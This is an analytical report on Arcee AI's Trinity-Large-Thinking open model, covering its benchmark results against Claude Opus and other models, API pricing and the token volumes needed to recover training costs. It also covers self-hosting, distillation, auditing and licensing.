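| Tau2-Airline | Serve simulated airline customers | 88.0 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Tau2-Telecom | Solve simulated phone customers' problems | 94.7 | 92.1 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 95.9 |
| BFCL v4 | Call software functions correctly | 70.1 | 77.0 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 68.3 |
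| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in software projects | 63.2 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 70.8 |
| IFBench | Obey precise rules about the output | 52.3 | 53.1 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Solve contest mathematics | 96.3 | 99.8 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 76.3 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer questions from many subjects | 83.4 | 89.1 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 87.1 |

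Trinity beat Opus on the two Tau2 tests and lost on the other seven. The first five rows are all agent tests of some kind, and Trinity's results on them were mixed. It was level with Opus or better at errands and customer service, but it failed to fix 37% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, against 24% for Opus. Atkins wrote that Arcee had not thought it could build the best open coding model with its money and schedule. On GPQA Diamond, Trinity gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Opus.

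The wins are also small. In Tau2-Airline, a second language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight, and the agent has to look up the booking, apply the airline's rules and make the right change. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so the six-point gap between Trinity and Opus is only three tasks. Another run could easily shrink or reverse the gap.

Trinity's IFBench score is a weakness in a model for agents, because the test checks rules such as exact word counts and formats, which software that reads a model's output often depends on. Trinity nearly tied Opus, but Opus does badly on this test for such a strong model, and all three Chinese models scored about 20 points higher than both. VentureBeat nevertheless treated the near tie as a sign that Arcee had solved Preview's trouble with instructions.

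Trinity scored higher than the Chinese models on PinchBench and Tau2-Airline and tied with Kimi on AIME. It came last of the four on SWE-bench Verified, IFBench and GPQA Diamond.

Arcee chose the tests and published the results. It doesn't say where most of its rivals' scores came from, except on SWE-bench Verified, where it says all the models used the same agent program. Arcee also advertises 98.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test that its table doesn't include. That figure may be a copying mistake, since the table lists 98.2 as GLM-5's score on Tau2-Telecom.

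### Twenty-three errands

PinchBench is the main evidence for the comparison with Opus, and Atkins cited it first. Trinity came second on it, just behind Opus 4.6. Kilo Code, which offers its users more than 500 models, created the test to help them choose one for OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act as a personal assistant.

Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* describes the 23 tasks, which include creating a calendar entry, looking up a share price, sorting emails by urgency, politely declining a meeting and summarising a PDF for a five-year-old. One task only checks that the agent responds to a greeting. These are useful things for an assistant to do, but most are short. They give little evidence of whether a model can work on a software project for hours, and Arcee was selling Trinity for long tasks.

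With 23 tasks, each one is worth 4.3 points, so the 1.4-point gap between Trinity and Opus is about a third of one task. Claude Opus graded the qualities that a script can't check, such as the tone of an email. If Opus prefers writing like its own, this would have hurt Trinity, so the real gap could be smaller, or Trinity could even be ahead.

Kilo Code later found serious faults in this version, which it describes in *PinchBench 2.0 is here*. The ranking used the average score on completed tasks, so an agent that did one easy task perfectly could outrank one that did all 23 well. The software sometimes graded a task before its record was complete, which gave wrong scores without any warning. At least one task was close to impossible. Nobody has suggested that Arcee exploited these faults, but they make the model's second place weak evidence of its ability.

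The new version has 148 tasks, up from 23. Kilo Code compared the original tasks with more than 780 examples of how people use OpenClaw and added the missing kinds of work, including server logs, meeting records and software deployment. The strongest models are still hard to tell apart. zhangshuibai's *PinchBench · Kilo Code 出品的 OpenClaw Agent Benchmark* puts leading models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 between 86% and 92%, and open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters around 35%. A high score shows that a model can run an everyday assistant, but not that it is as good as Opus.

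### What independent testers found

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on models from many developers, found that Trinity scored 75.2% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 76.3% that Arcee had reported. Trinity's score of 31.9 on the Intelligence Index, the company's overall measure, was much less flattering. Design for Online's *Arcee AI: Trinity Large Thinking*, a directory entry from May 2026, reproduces these results.

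The index averages a set of difficult tests. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that when version 4.0 came out in early 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 51, Claude Opus 4.5 had 49 and the best open model, GLM-4.7, had 42. If Trinity's score is from the same version, as the dates suggest, the model was 17 points behind Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the Opus that Arcee compared it with, and ten points behind GLM-4.7, which was available before Trinity's release.

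The comparison with GLM-4.7 is the most informative, because that model uses the GLM-4.5 base, which Sirovatka and colleagues found comparable to Trinity's. If they are right, most of the ten-point gap probably comes from post-training, which was supposed to be Arcee's strength. GLM-4.7's larger number of active parameters may explain some of the gap.

Model size explains very little of the difference in scores. These are the June 2026 scores of some other open models, from a copy of the ranking by MEO Advisors.

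| Model | Country | Total parameters | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 122 billion | 41.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 31 billion | 39.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | about 120 billion | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | China | 9 billion | 32.4 |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | US | about 398 billion | 31.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | US | 26 billion | 31.2 |

Qwen3.5-9B has about 2% of Trinity's parameters and scored slightly higher. Trinity ranked 52nd in the whole list, just below o4-mini, a small closed model that OpenAI had released a year before Trinity-Large-Thinking. Training a 400-billion-parameter model was an achievement for a company of Arcee's size, but a model's capability depends at least as much on its data and post-training as on its parameter count.

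The index is an imperfect guide to Trinity's value because it includes physics research problems and obscure facts that an assistant rarely needs. Artificial Analysis also gave Trinity 56.4 on a separate index of agent tasks. That score can't be compared directly with the 31.9, because the tests differ in difficulty, but it fits the evidence that Trinity is better at using tools than at answering hard questions.

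Atkins made a more careful claim than the launch page did, calling Trinity the strongest open model from outside China "on many axes". This may be true of some agent tests, but it is not true of general ability. Google released Gemma 4 the same week, and its 31-billion-parameter version beat Trinity by seven points on the index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was eight months old, also scored slightly higher than Trinity.

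VentureBeat's table of US open models mixes up tests, so it doesn't settle the question. It puts an IFBench score for gpt-oss in the PinchBench row and gives Gemma 4 the same PinchBench score that Arcee lists for Opus. The rows with matching labels show the same split as the other evidence. Trinity scored 88.0 on Tau2-Airline, ahead of Gemma 4 at 76.9 and gpt-oss at 65.8, but its 76.3 on GPQA Diamond was behind Gemma 4's 84.3 and gpt-oss's 80.1.

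In April 2026, a US company that wanted an open model for customer service had a good reason to try Trinity. For most other work, Gemma 4 was easier to run and did better on general tests. If the company would also accept Chinese models, Trinity had few clear advantages.

### How long it stayed competitive

The comparison with Opus 4.6 went out of date within a month. By 29 April, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, which ranks models on office work done with a web browser and a command line. By 3 June, Artificial Analysis had Claude Opus 4.8 in first place, 121 points ahead of GPT-5.5. The scores work like chess ratings, so a lead of that size means winning about two in three comparisons.

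Open models improved almost as fast. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, eleven weeks after Trinity-Large-Thinking. In August, Willison (2026) reported in *9 posts tagged "artificial-analysis"* that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point less than GLM-5.2 and a new DeepSeek model. Its 27 billion parameters take up about 54 gigabytes, compared with 800 for Trinity. A customer free to use a Chinese model could then get far better general performance than Trinity's on much cheaper hardware.

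Trinity's score has since dropped to 11, according to Artificial Analysis' page on Arcee's models from autumn 2026. It fell because Artificial Analysis replaced many of the tests with harder ones. Raschka (2026) warns that differences between scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. For example, Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 on version 5.0, which came out in November, but that doesn't make it weaker than Trinity, which scored 31.9 on an earlier version.

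The version of the tests used for the August scores isn't stated. But Trinity scored about 32 on the older tests and 11 on the newer ones, so it was probably at least 20 points behind Qwen 3.8 27B on any version in between.

By December 2026 the leading closed models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, several releases beyond the Opus model that Arcee had compared Trinity-Large-Thinking with. Trinity-Large-Thinking was no longer close to the best open models either. In November it was still the first model listed on Arcee AI's home page, *Building Open Intelligence*, because Arcee had not yet released a larger or newer one. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) had announced the company's next big model in July, less than four months after Trinity-Large-Thinking came out.

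How long Trinity was competitive depends on the buyer. It was near the best closed models on a few agent tests for about four weeks. As an open model for tool use, it was a sensible choice for perhaps two to four months, until the summer's releases. Buyers who insisted on a US model had fewer alternatives and may have had reason to keep using it longer, though Gemma 4 was a strong competitor from the start. These are estimates, because nobody has published scores over time for Trinity and its rivals on the same unchanged agent test.

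A lead in this field normally lasts a few months. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its capabilities index for about a year after March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. Arcee had far less money than the companies in that ranking and started further behind.

If Arcee had to earn back its $20 million within four months of releasing Thinking, it would need $5 million a month after paying for the servers. If it had from Preview's release in January until the middle of August, about six and a half months, it would need roughly $3 million a month. Either monthly figure is more than Arcee earned in a year at its 2024 level. Customers don't replace a working model every time a better one appears, so income from systems already built on Trinity could continue for longer. New customers, however, would compare Trinity with the other models available to download at the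 time.

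## Selling access through an API

At launch, Arcee charged $0.25 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens for Trinity-Large-Thinking. At those prices, it would have needed to process tens of trillions of tokens to earn back $20 million, and paid use appears to have been far below that, based on the known usage figures. By November 2026, Arcee had apparently stopped hosting the model.

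### How a host earns money

A host runs a model on GPUs and charges customers for the tokens they send and receive. Trinity's licence lets any company do this without paying Arcee. A rival host therefore only has to cover the cost of its servers, while Arcee also has to recover what it spent on training.

Output costs more than input because the model can process all the tokens of a prompt together but writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the GPUs have to read parameters from memory again. If the machine answers many customers at once, they share much of that reading. The rent is the same however busy the machine is, so each token costs less to produce when it serves more customers at once.

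Atkins told Interconnects that Trinity Large would run on eight H100s if its parameters were stored in 8-bit form. At SemiAnalysis's March 2026 price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, eight H100s cost $18.80 an hour. devtake's *Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking is a 399B open MoE* gives the model's output speed as 118 tokens per second, so one customer receiving output non-stop would pay 38 cents an hour for it. About 50 such customers at once would cover the rent, though in practice it would take somewhat more, because each answer slows down as others join. Customers also pay for input, which reduces the number needed.

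Arcee had some advantages as a host. It says the sparse design makes Trinity two to three times as fast as models of similar size on the same hardware. NVIDIA describes further savings, such as sending each conversation back to the machine that still holds the results of processing its earlier text. Rivals would have to do some of this work themselves, but they could start easily. vLLM's developers publish a single command for running Trinity-Large-Thinking on eight H200s with their open-source serving software, which Arcee also uses.

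### Prices and rival hosts

Many developers buy access through OpenRouter, a website that offers more than 500 models from over 80 providers with one account and interface. Customers buy credits in advance and can spend them on any model. If several companies host the same model, OpenRouter can send a request to the cheapest one or to one that is available.

| Seller of Trinity | Date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
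|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee | April 2026 | $0.25 | $0.90 |
| Lowest price on OpenRouter | May 2026 | $0.22 | $0.85 |
| Arcee | August 2026 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| DigitalOcean | undated | $0.25 | $0.90 |
| Vercel | November 2026 | $0.25 | $0.90 |

The $0.22 was probably Parasail's price, since Parasail was the only host besides Arcee on a copy of OpenRouter's page for the model. DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* also lists a rate of $0.06 for cached input, text the host has recently processed and can reuse. Like OpenRouter, Vercel sells access through a gateway, so another company may be running the model for it.

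These differences are only a few cents, and Arcee had few hosts to compete with. modelcompare.dev's *arcee* (2026) listed only one host for Trinity-Large-Thinking on 18 August, at the price Arcee was then charging. Arcee probably faced a bigger problem from competing open models than from other hosts of Trinity.

On 13 August, Arcee began selling access to other developers' open models. Arcee AI's *Arcee Open Models API* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at $1.40 and $4.40, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at $3 and $15. Hosts can therefore charge much more for some open models than Arcee charges for Trinity, even though the weights are free. Part of the difference presumably reflects higher running costs.

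Customers can also leave quickly. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, describes how services that choose a model for each request turn models into "interchangeable commodities". In August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stripe reportedly finalizes deal to buy AI model router OpenRouter* (2026), Stripe was close to buying one such service, OpenRouter, for more than $7 billion. That was several times Arcee's valuation the following month.

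Hosts also drop models quickly. Baseten announced in *Model API Deprecation (GLM 5.1, GLM 5, Kimi K2.5, Nemotron Super 120B)* that it would switch off those four models on 24 July because stronger ones were available. Two of them, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, were among the rivals Arcee had compared Trinity-Large-Thinking with in April.

### 3.37 trillion tokens, mostly unpaid

Arcee's best-known usage figure comes from Atkins, who wrote that Preview served 3.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in its first two months, an average of more than 50 billion a day. But Preview was free there, so the usage brought in no revenue from customers. Arcee had to supply the GPUs, and Atkins wrote that the traffic hit them "like a freight train". In April he said Preview would stay free but run on less hardware.

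The free months still helped Arcee by testing its serving software under heavy load and giving developers a reason to try a model from a company few of them knew. But usage in those months doesn't show how many of those developers would have paid.

Based on Preview's traffic, VentureBeat described it as the most-used open model in the US across OpenRouter as a whole. Atkins made the narrower claim that Preview ranked first in the US and fourth globally in OpenRouter's collection of models for OpenClaw, a personal-assistant program. He probably meant that it was the most popular US-made open model there, not that Americans used it more than any other model. Either way, the ranking covers only OpenClaw use through OpenRouter and misses everyone who downloads a model and runs it privately. Preview was also free, which must have helped, especially for an assistant that can run all day.

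Trinity-Large-Thinking looks much less used than Preview. NVIDIA reports that it processed 55.2 billion tokens on Kilo Code and 25.6 billion on OpenClaw in under three weeks. Preview handled about the same total, 81 billion, on OpenRouter on its peak day, 1 March. The comparison is inexact because Thinking also had users elsewhere. But in June, OpenRouter's page for a free version of Thinking showed 5.79 billion tokens a week, compared with almost 400 billion a week for Preview earlier in the year.

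Some of the 81 billion tokens were free, because Arcee didn't charge for Thinking in OpenClaw for the first five days. If customers had paid for every token, Arcee would have earned about $73,000 for all output tokens, or about $22,000 for mostly input tokens, as is usual for agents. The lower figure is about $1,000 a day, enough to rent two machines with eight H100s each.

### How many tokens would pay back $20 million?

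The simplest calculation uses only the output price:

$20 million ÷ $0.90 per million tokens ≈ 22 trillion output tokens

At that price, Preview's 3.37 trillion tokens would have brought in about $3 million. Both results are too optimistic because they count every token as output and leave out the cost of serving the model.

Most of an agent's tokens are input, because at each step the program typically sends the model the whole conversation so far, including files and search results, and gets back a short instruction. On one day soon after launch, OpenRouter's page for Trinity-Large-Thinking showed 425 million tokens of input and about 11 million of output, including the model's reasoning, a ratio of 39 to 1. At this ratio, customers pay on average about $0.27 per million tokens, and more than 90% of the bill is for input. Arcee's later cut in the output price from $0.90 to $0.80 per million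 tokens would have lowered such a bill by about 1%.

The table shows how the result changes with the token mix and the margin, which is the share of revenue left after serving costs. The margins are assumptions, since Arcee hasn't published its own.

| Mix of tokens | Average price per million | Value of 3.37 trillion tokens | Tokens needed, no serving cost | Tokens needed, 50% margin | Tokens needed, 20% margin |
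|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All output | $0.90 | $3.0 million | 22 trillion | 44 trillion | 111 trillion |
| 3 input to 1 output | $0.41 | $1.4 million | 48 trillion | 97 trillion | 242 trillion |
| 39 input to 1 output | $0.27 | $0.9 million | 75 trillion | 150 trillion | 375 trillion |
| 39 to 1, with 80% of input cached at $0.06 | $0.12 | $0.4 million | 169 trillion | 338 trillion | 846 trillion |

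The third row, at a 50% margin, is a reasonable guess for a model that mostly runs agents. Arcee would then need to sell 150 trillion tokens to earn its money back, which would take more than seven years at Preview's rate. Trinity stayed competitive for about six and a half months. To earn the money back in that time, Arcee would have needed about 23 trillion paid tokens a month, nearly 8% of the roughly 300 trillion a month that OpenRouter was handling for all its models by September.

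A higher margin wouldn't help Arcee much. Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* puts Anthropic's margin at 85%, presumably before research costs. At that margin, Arcee would still need to sell 88 trillion tokens. Arcee would also struggle to keep a margin that high, because another host could offer the same model for less, whereas Anthropic decides who may sell Claude.

A company planning to recover its training costs by selling API access should start with the number of paid tokens it expects, split into new input, cached input and output, rather than with total traffic during a free trial.

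### Is it really 96% cheaper than Claude Opus?

Arcee advertised Trinity-Large-Thinking as about 96% cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That is correct for output tokens, which cost $25 per million on Opus. Opus input tokens cost $5 per million, according to devtake, so Trinity was 95% cheaper on input. NVIDIA's figure of "around 20x" cheaper equals a 95% discount.

But customers want finished tasks, and the models may need different numbers of tokens and fail at different rates. Arcee's launch post gives no token counts per task, so this illustration uses the same assumed counts for both models: a million input tokens and 25,000 output tokens for each attempt to fix a software bug. The success rates in the illustration are Arcee's published scores on SWE-bench Verified.

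| | Trinity-Large-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $0.27 | $5.63 |
| Bugs fixed | 63.2% | 75.6% |
| Cost per fixed bug | $0.43 | $7.44 |
| Cost per fixed bug if Trinity needs three times the tokens | $1.29 | $7.44 |

Trinity costs 94% less than Opus per fixed bug if both use the same number of tokens, and 83% less if Trinity uses three times as many. It would have to use about 17 times as many tokens before it cost more.

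Caching could narrow the price gap. DigitalOcean's price list shows that Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price for cached text with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the same discount applied to Opus 4.6 and covered 80% of the input, an attempt with Opus would cost about $2. Trinity would then be 94% cheaper per attempt at a host that charged $0.06 for cached input, but only about 87% cheaper at a host that gave no discount.

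The cost of failures matters more than any of this. In the example, Opus would cost about $535 more than Trinity on 100 bugs and fix about 12 more, which works out to $43 for each extra fix. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, Opus is cheaper if fixing one of those extra bugs by hand takes more than 26 minutes.

A customer with reliable tests could try Trinity first and send only the failures to Opus. In the example, this would cost about $234 per 100 bugs instead of $563 for Opus alone, and would fix at least as many. This result depends on the tests catching Trinity's mistakes, which they won't always do.

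The advertised saving is most convincing for everyday errands and simulated customer service, where the two models scored about the same. But a buyer could also compare Trinity with other cheap models for those jobs. On Arcee's August price list, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost a little over half as much as Trinity for work that used 39 input tokens per output token.

### Why Arcee ran an API anyway

Arcee had doubts about hosting from the start. In January Atkins told Interconnects that the right move might be "to let other people host it" while Arcee invested in tools for customising the models, though he said Arcee would invest heavily in its API if it saw tremendous growth there. He also thought hosts of open models needed to match the features of the large labs' APIs, such as prompt caching. Adding those features means more engineering work for a small team.

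Atkins valued OpenRouter as a place for developers to discover the model. Arcee also wanted practice at running a large service, and described the January release as a preview of its hosting platform as much as of the model. When it added other developers' models in August, it said it could also learn which models people chose for which tasks and use this to improve future Trinity models. These benefits could justify an API that only breaks even, provided they lead to better models or to customers who pay for something else.

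In November, however, Arcee AI's *Pricing* listed six models from Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, and none from Arcee. Arcee AI's *Trinity Family* marked Nano, Mini and Trinity-Large-Thinking as "Not Hosted". Neither document gives a reason. Low demand is a plausible one, since Trinity-Large-Thinking takes up a whole eight-GPU machine even when few people use it.

Arcee was now selling access to Chinese models that it hadn't paid to train, just as any rival could sell access to Trinity. Customers who wanted Trinity through an API had to use another host, such as DigitalOcean. Arcee would earn nothing from their use unless it had a separate agreement with the host, and it hasn't announced one with DigitalOcean.

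## Selling customisation and control over the model

When Arcee stopped hosting Trinity-Large-Thinking, anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using it. Some businesses will pay for that control, and others will pay for a model that does their particular job well. There is demand for such services: Fireworks (2026), a US company that trains and serves custom models for customers such as Uber and Shopify, announced in July that it had annualised revenue of $1 billion. But Trinity's licence lets anyone, including Fireworks, train and serve custom versions of the model, and Arcee has disclosed no revenue from this work.

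Customers don't need to pay Arcee for permission to customise the model, so it can only charge for help, tools, hardware and information. The last column lists possible products, most of which have no published price.

| Use of the weights | What the customer needs | What Arcee could charge for |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the model | Hardware to run it and people who can design tests | Records of the training data, help with an audit |
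| Self-host | Eight large GPUs for Trinity Large, or one for Mini | Installation, support, faster serving software |
| Post-train | Good examples or automatic checks, and much more memory | Staff time, training tools, rented GPUs |
| Distil into Mini or Nano | A large model that already does the job well, and real inputs | The same, plus hosting the small model |

### Running Trinity on the customer's own machines

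The main obstacle to self-hosting is memory. A parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large, 398 billion parameters | 796 GB | 398 GB | 199 GB |
| Trinity Mini, 26 billion | 52 GB | 26 GB | 13 GB |
| Trinity Nano, 6 billion | 12 GB | 6 GB | 3 GB |

Eight H100s with 80 GB of memory each have 640 GB in total. Trinity Large fits at 8 bits, with about 240 GB left over for the conversations in progress, but it doesn't fit at 16 bits. The serving command on Arcee AI's model page uses 16-bit numbers, so a customer who copies it onto eight H100s will run out of memory. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, have enough memory for the 16-bit version. For companies that want the machine in their own building, Dell's version of the model page lists one of Dell's H200 servers as compatible.

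Atkins told Interconnects that eight H100s would run the 8-bit version fast but serve somewhat fewer people at once. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits can also make the model somewhat less accurate, so the customer should measure the loss on its own tasks.

A customer who accepts slower output can use less hardware. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* gives a command for running a 4-bit version in llama.cpp, a free program that also works on ordinary processors. Only 13 billion parameters are active for each token, so the processor has to read about 6.5 GB per token. A server that reads 300 GB a second therefore can't exceed about 46 tokens per second for one user, which is enough for a trial but too slow for a whole department.

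Self-hosting Trinity Large rarely saves money compared with using an API. Eight H100s at $2.35 an hour each cost about $13,700 a month. At Arcee's launch prices, that would buy roughly 50 billion tokens in an agent's usual mix of input and output. Customers mostly self-host for other reasons. Atkins mentioned privacy, security, the US health-data law HIPAA and the security standard SOC 2.

### Which checkpoint to start from

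Atkins expected most customers to start from the finished model. His example was a search agent that makes 30 tool calls before it answers. Trinity-Large-Thinking already has the general skills for this, so customers only have to teach it about their own tools and documents.

An earlier checkpoint makes more sense if the model lacks the underlying knowledge, such as knowledge of a programming language that hardly appeared in its pretraining data. The customer could continue pretraining Base on text about that language, but would then have to teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and reason, which is a much larger job. Training the finished model on a lot of new text instead might make it forget some of those skills. An Arcee researcher found a way to reduce this forgetting only three days before post-training of Trinity Large began, and Atkins decided not to risk an untested method.

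TrueBase, the checkpoint saved after 10 trillion tokens of training, is usually a poor starting point for a product. Atkins had noticed that models such as Qwen became easier to post-train once their developers added instruction data late in pretraining, and TrueBase has none. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* reports an MMLU-Pro score of 51.6% for TrueBase and 66.0% for Base. TrueBase can also handle only 8,192 tokens at a time. It suits researchers, or the rare customer who wants to control all the later training.

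Post-training needs far more memory than running the model. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. For Trinity Large that is 6.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 80 H100s. Customers can reduce this by training only part of the model, though the machine still has to hold all the weights. AI Engineer describes Arcee's own method, Spectrum, which trains the most useful parts of the layers and freezes the others.

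Mixture-of-experts models are also awkward to post-train. Arcee had trouble post-training Mini and Nano on the 64 H100s it normally used, and Atkins warned against mixing examples from models that write out their reasoning in different formats. Few companies outside the AI industry have staff with this expertise, which is a plausible reason for them to hire Arcee.

### Teaching a small model to process invoices

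Atkins gives invoice processing as an example of a skill to distil from Trinity Large. Suppose a wholesaler has 50,000 old invoices and the correct accounting entry for each. The volumes below are assumptions.

1. Convert the scans to text, because Trinity can't read images.
2. Try Trinity Large on a few hundred invoices. If it makes many mistakes, post-train it or pick a better teacher, since Mini would learn the same mistakes.
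3. Run it on the rest and save its reasoning and answers. At 2,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens per invoice, this costs about $93 at Arcee's launch prices.
4. Throw out answers that don't match the accounts, or where the items and tax don't add up to the total.
5. Train Mini on the remaining answers. This takes about an hour on eight H100s, even at a tenth of their rated speed.
6. Test Mini on invoices from suppliers that were not in the training set. If it still makes arithmetic mistakes, use the check from step 4 as a reward in reinforcement learning.
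7. Install Mini on one GPU at the wholesaler's office, and send any invoice that fails the check to a person.

Because Arcee owns the weights of the teacher, Trinity Large, it can distil more information into the student, Mini. For each token, Mini can learn from the probabilities Trinity Large gave to every alternative as well as from the token it chose. For example, a student trained on a teacher's estimate that a blurred digit is 70% likely to be a 3 and 25% likely to be an 8 also learns that the two are easy to confuse. This method is simplest when teacher and student share a vocabulary, as the Trinity models do. Arcee gives away software for it, called DistillKit.

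Mini needs one H100, which rents for about $1,700 a month, so hosting it would save the wholesaler $12,000 a month compared with hosting Trinity Large. But the API would process a thousand invoices for under $2, so renting a GPU for Mini is cheaper only at more than 900,000 invoices a month. A smaller card would lower that number, but for most companies the reason to host Mini would be that their invoices have to stay in-house.

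The computing in this example costs a few hundred dollars at most, even with several attempts. Nearly all the other costs are for staff to clean up the records, write the checks and connect the model to the accounting software, so Arcee would mostly be selling their time.

### What inspection can reveal

In January VentureBeat wrote that TrueBase would let companies in regulated industries carry out "authentic audits". Comparing it with later versions of the model helps show when a bias appeared. Suppose a bank finds that Trinity-Large-Thinking gives lower ratings to loan applicants with foreign names. If TrueBase does the same, the bias came from the first 10 trillion tokens of training. If Base does it but TrueBase doesn't, the bias probably came from the last 7 trillion. If only Thinking does it, the likely cause is post-training, which is the cheapest stage to redo. The comparison is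 imperfect because TrueBase isn't trained to follow instructions, so the bank would have to rewrite its questions as text for the model to continue.

Much of TrueBase's training text was written by other models, and TrueBase has probably picked up some of their habits. VentureBeat's description of it as showing what a model learns "from raw data alone" is therefore misleading.

Arcee does not appear to have published the training data or its full training code. Sirovatka and colleagues explain the architecture and training methods in detail and link to the checkpoints. The model page names DatologyAI as data partner but doesn't link to a dataset. When Arcee released AFM-4.5B, Atkins described DatologyAI's data pipeline as proprietary. The training code is a heavily modified version of TorchTitan, and the public version of TorchTitan doesn't include Arcee's changes. Another developer could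 copy much of the method but couldn't reproduce the model.

The weights are a poor substitute for the training data. Auditors can sometimes use them to show that a text was in the data, since a model that reproduces pages of a novel was almost certainly trained on that text. But they can't show that a text was left out, because models don't memorise most of their training data. They also can't tell from the weights whether anyone had permission to use a text.

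Testing has a similar limit, because it can find bad behaviour but can't rule it out on inputs nobody tried. Auditors still learn more with the weights than through a closed API, since they can study the model's internal calculations and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model.

Sirovatka and colleagues argue that businesses need to know where data came from, and benefit from not relying on "opaque third-party checkpoints". But for a customer, Trinity is itself a third-party checkpoint, and its data is private. Its country of origin gives it an advantage over Qwen, but outsiders can learn little more about its data than about Qwen's.

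Buyers have particular reason to be careful about copyright. VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking* reported that "tremendous effort" had gone into excluding copyrighted books and material with unclear licensing. Arcee had used almost the same words about AFM-4.5B in June 2025, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Arcee opens up new enterprise-focused, customizable AI model AFM-4.5B*. The claim may hold for Trinity too, because DatologyAI prepared both datasets. But most web pages are also under copyright, so a dataset without copyrighted books can still contain copyrighted text.

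A cautious buyer would benefit more from a written list of sources and a promise to cover legal costs if someone sues. The list is one of the few things Arcee could sell that rival hosts can't.

### Why Arcee gave up on restrictive licences

Arcee twice tried to make larger companies pay for a licence, and dropped the idea both times.

Arcee first tried this with MergeKit, its popular software for merging models. In February 2025, *Meet MergeKit v0.1* (Goddard and Atkins, 2025) announced that the software would move to the Business Source License. Large corporations and very successful startups would need a commercial licence to use it in production, which would include access to Charles Goddard, MergeKit's creator. Goddard and Atkins feared that unrestricted use by big companies could make it impossible to keep developing the software.

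On 31 October Arcee went back to the LGPL, a standard open-source licence under which companies can use MergeKit in commercial products. Atkins (2025), in *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots*, explained that the custom licence put people off because engineers had to ask their lawyers about it even when they were allowed to use the software. He later gave Interconnects another reason, which was that a company could have one of its researchers recreate MergeKit in a week instead of paying Arcee thousands of dollars.

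The second attempt was AFM-4.5B, in July 2025. The *Arcee Model License* let companies with annual revenue below $1.75 million (Arcee's own was $2 million in 2024) use the model commercially for free. They could also sell products built on it to larger companies, as long as those companies didn't receive or run the weights.

Arcee must have changed AFM-4.5B's licence after the launch, and by the end of October the model was under Apache 2.0. VentureBeat's article from the time of the launch describes the revenue limit, and Atkins talked about it in January 2026. However, Atkins wrote in his MergeKit post that the model had launched under Apache 2.0, and the summary above the original launch announcement now gives that licence too.

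Arcee AI moved Trinity from Apache 2.0 to OpenMDW-1.1 in May 2026, which makes no difference to its income. The company gave a technical reason for the change. Apache was written for source code, and how it applies to weights, settings, test materials and data can be unclear. OpenMDW covers everything in a release. The previous version, *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0*, as reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. Nvidia also plans to use OpenMDW-1.1 for future Nemotron models, so corporate lawyers may only have to study the license once.

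Moonshot AI chose different licence terms for Kimi K3. Willison reports that a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This could give Moonshot a share of what big hosts earn. Moonshot can ask for that because K3 is among the strongest open models and hosts want to offer it. Arcee would have less bargaining power with Trinity, since a host could offer another model instead.

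### Customers and partners

The only customer Arcee names in the available material is Guild Education, a career-development company that used its earlier service business. Arcee says it trained a small model for Guild on half a million conversations with the company's career coaches. It also says in the same announcement that an unnamed insurer improved a model's performance by 63% and cut deployment costs by 82%. Arcee chose both examples, and the insurer's figures are hard to judge without its test or starting costs. The available material names no comparable customer for a customised version of Trinity.

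Arcee can reach buyers for Trinity through several partners. AAP names Clarifai as the main launch and hosting partner for the first Trinity models. NVIDIA mentioned plans to offer Trinity through Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry. This could help, because Arcee's earlier customers often chose where to run a model based on their existing cloud contracts.

The most promising partner may be Vista Equity Partners, an investment firm that owns many business-software companies and co-led Arcee's Series B. Garfinkle reports that Arcee will work extensively with companies in Vista's portfolio. These companies have customer data to protect and products to which they could add a custom model. Sales to them would bring in income, but would be weaker evidence of demand than sales to companies with no connection to an Arcee investor.

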